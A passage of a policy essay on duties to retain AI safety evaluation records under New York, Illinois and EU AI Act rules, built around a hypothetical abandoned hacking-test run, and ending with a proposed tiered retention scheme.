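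The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to follow its published framework and to summarise its risk assessments and their results with each new model. It also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published.

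In the hacking test, an auditor could reasonably ask for every run behind the 60%, because without them it is hard to judge whether a published figure is misleading. But the Act doesn't require the developer to have kept those runs. If the developer tested the model in February 2028 using Inspect's batch command with its default settings, the command may have deleted the logs of failed runs long before an auditor arrived that December.

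The auditor could then report the missing logs as a weakness in the developer's internal controls, which the audit report has to assess in detail. If the developer had committed in its framework to keeping such logs, the auditor would also have to describe a material loss as a deviation. This may persuade developers to keep more records than the Act requires, since few would want to publish an audit report that describes missing test records.

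The developer may also require the auditor to read everything on its premises, and limit note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits protect secrets, but under auditing standards, auditors are normally expected to document the evidence for their conclusions. If the auditor can't keep a copy of a log, nobody can check whether the developer changed it after the audit. A list of file hashes would solve this, as long as the developer lets the auditor write them down.

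The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, but it may redact trade secrets and security details first. Even when those officials ask for the report, the developer may give them a redacted version. The developer must keep the complete report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. New York's June text set the same period for test records, but this requirement covers the auditor's report and not the evidence behind it.

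An employee could fill some of the gaps. The Act protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the agency, the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The engineer who stopped the run might be able to report a misleading score safely. But the Act doesn't list the auditor among those recipients, even though the auditor is most likely to be looking for a missing run.

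A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in New York, the list of violations doesn't include failing to retain records.

### Evaluation records under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York and Illinois.

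Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and document tests in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Annex XI requires the technical documentation for these models to include a detailed description of how the developer evaluated them, with the criteria, metrics and results. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the documentation for 10 years after the model goes on the market.

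A description of an evaluation can leave out much of what its log contains. The developer in the example could describe the 100 tasks, the final prompt and the grader, and report a result of 60%. The Act doesn't explicitly require the developer to list the runs it stopped.

The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show how they meet the Act's requirements, although signing isn't conclusive proof that they do. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories update their basic documentation when the model changes and keep the old versions until 10 years after the model's release. They also protect the documentation from "unintended alterations", a phrase that covers accidents better than deliberate rewriting. The chapter also calls for control of the documentation's integrity, but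 doesn't require an audit trail.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least 10 years after the model's release. They also track the main decisions in their risk assessments, and can compile this information at the request of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

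A verifier would learn more from the report that a signatory sends to the AI Office about each model under Measure 7.3. The report has to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any transcripts that matter for understanding a risk. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample later.

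Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but they have a 59% chance of missing a fault that affects one transcript in ten. The developer also chooses the samples, and if it took all five from the published run, the AI Office would see no sign of the abandoned run in them. The requirement to include all relevant results is therefore more useful here than the samples.

Under that requirement, a signatory should report the 70% result because it was above the developer's own threshold of 65%. Even if the developer argues that a faulty prompt made the result irrelevant, it should have a record under Measure 10.1 of its decision to stop the run and change the prompt, because that decision was a major step in the risk assessment. The run that ended after a server failure may not need to be reported, because its 90 attempts may add little to anyone's understanding of the risk.

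It is less clear that a signatory must keep the stopped run's 120 transcripts. The 10-year period applies to descriptions and results. A developer needs the transcripts to answer a later request for more samples, but Measure 7.3 sets no period for keeping them.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. Under Article 91, it can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request has to state its purpose, specify the information and set a deadline.

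The Commission could uncover the abandoned run by asking the developer to list every run of this test on this model, including those it stopped, with the score at that point. If the developer left out the 70%, the Commission could fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times New York's maximum for a first violation.

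The Commission can routinely ask every developer this question without suspecting anything. To check the answer, it needs a record such as a run register or computing records, but the Act doesn't clearly require either. If the documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code.

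Companies that haven't signed the Code must still comply with the Act, but they can choose another way to show that they do. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. The Commission can ask non-signatories for the same information, but it would have to rely on the Act's general wording instead of a specific promise to report all relevant results. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

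| Rule | What the developer must keep about its tests | For how long | Who may see it | Does this cover the run stopped at 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2025 text | Tests and results used in assessments, in replicable detail | Deployment plus five years | No express right for anyone | Arguably |
| New York, final text | Redacted parts of published documents | Five years | No express right for anyone | No |
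| Illinois | Redacted parts of published documents; the audit report | Five years; deployment plus five years for the report | The auditor sees what the audit reasonably requires; officials and the public get a redacted report | No, but an auditor can ask for it |
| EU AI Act alone | A detailed description of evaluations and their results | 10 years, for companies from outside the EU | The AI Office and national authorities | Unclear |
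| EU Code of Practice | The same, with all relevant results and the main decisions | At least 10 years | The AI Office | The score and the decision, very probably; the transcripts, perhaps not |

None of these rules matches the American drug laboratories' duty to keep complete data from every test.

### Objections to compulsory retention

The objection about storage is the easiest to answer with numbers. Suppose a developer does 10,000 evaluation runs a year and each log is 5 gigabytes, for a total of 50 terabytes. At about $23 per terabyte per month, a typical price for ordinary cloud storage, keeping one year's logs would cost around $14,000 a year, or about $138,000 over ten years. That is roughly a third of what METR estimates its review of the Hugging Face incident used in model credits. Staff time to organise the files and keep old graders working would probably cost more. A rule that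 covered every training transcript would be far more expensive, because reinforcement learning can generate millions of them.

Personal data is a better reason for limits, because transcripts can contain the names of testers, web pages that an agent visited or messages from employees. European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data that they no longer need, and lets people ask for deletion. Companies can keep the data when EU or national law requires it, so a clear European retention duty would make a developer's position easier. An American state law wouldn't give the developer the same protection in Europe. Developers can avoid much of the problem by replacing names with codes before they archive a log.

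Hazardous content is more serious. A transcript of a successful hacking task may contain a working attack, and one from a biology test may contain dangerous instructions. The developer usually keeps the model too, and it could produce the same material again. But a model's files may take up terabytes and need expensive computers to run, while a thief could carry a few hundred transcripts on a memory stick and read them without special equipment. Theft would also reveal private test tasks, making them useless for testing later models.

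Deleting the hazardous transcripts early would reduce this danger, but a verifier most needs to see them. It would be better to encrypt them, store them offline and let cleared specialists read them on site. Illinois's limits on copying make more sense for this material than for a list of scores.

Companies also worry about litigation. If an attacker used the model to break into a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could demand the company's test records and find the 70%. New York and Illinois don't let private parties sue over violations of their AI laws, but a court could still order a company to produce records in an ordinary lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to keep few records or run fewer tests.

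A retention rule on its own could make safety worse by leading companies to run fewer tests. It works better alongside a duty to test, as in the EU. A full record also protects a company that acted reasonably. If the old prompt gave away part of the solution, the log is the best proof, and a company that has deleted it will struggle to explain why it ignored the higher score. Companies that destroy records when they can foresee a lawsuit also risk penalties from American courts.

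### Tiered retention

These objections are much stronger for some records than for others, so a law doesn't have to treat all records alike. The periods below are illustrative.

| Record | Minimum period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Run register: model, test, times, score, and why the run ended | 10 years after release | Regulator and auditor |
| Prompts, settings, scoring code and the grader's verdicts | Deployment plus five years | Auditor; regulator on request |
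| Ordinary transcripts | Three years, and until an auditor has covered the period | Auditor, who chooses the sample |
| Transcripts with hazardous content | The same, encrypted and offline | Cleared specialists, on the premises |

The register takes the least storage of these records and carries the least risk. At two kilobytes per entry, 10,000 runs would need 20 megabytes. Entries contain no attack code and need no names, so the objections about storage, privacy and hazardous content hardly apply to it. Yet the register alone would be enough to show a regulator that the developer stopped a run at 70%. Competitors could learn something from a stolen register, and lawyers could still demand it, but companies already accept those risks with their financial accounts.

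Investigators would lose some evidence if transcripts had shorter retention periods. After three years, an investigator would know that the abandoned run scored 70%, but might be unable to tell whether the old prompt had given away the solution. The law could reduce this loss by extending the period for runs that scored near or above a safety threshold, and for any run that staff stopped by hand.

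Developers would also have a reason to put an unwelcome run in the category with the shortest retention period. An engineer who sees 70% might relabel the run as a debugging exercise. The law should therefore require each run's category to be set when the run starts, before anyone knows the score, and let the developer change it only to a category with a longer retention period. When the developer deletes a transcript, it should leave the file's hash, the deletion date and the reason in the register, so that a later auditor can tell a scheduled deletion from a missing file.
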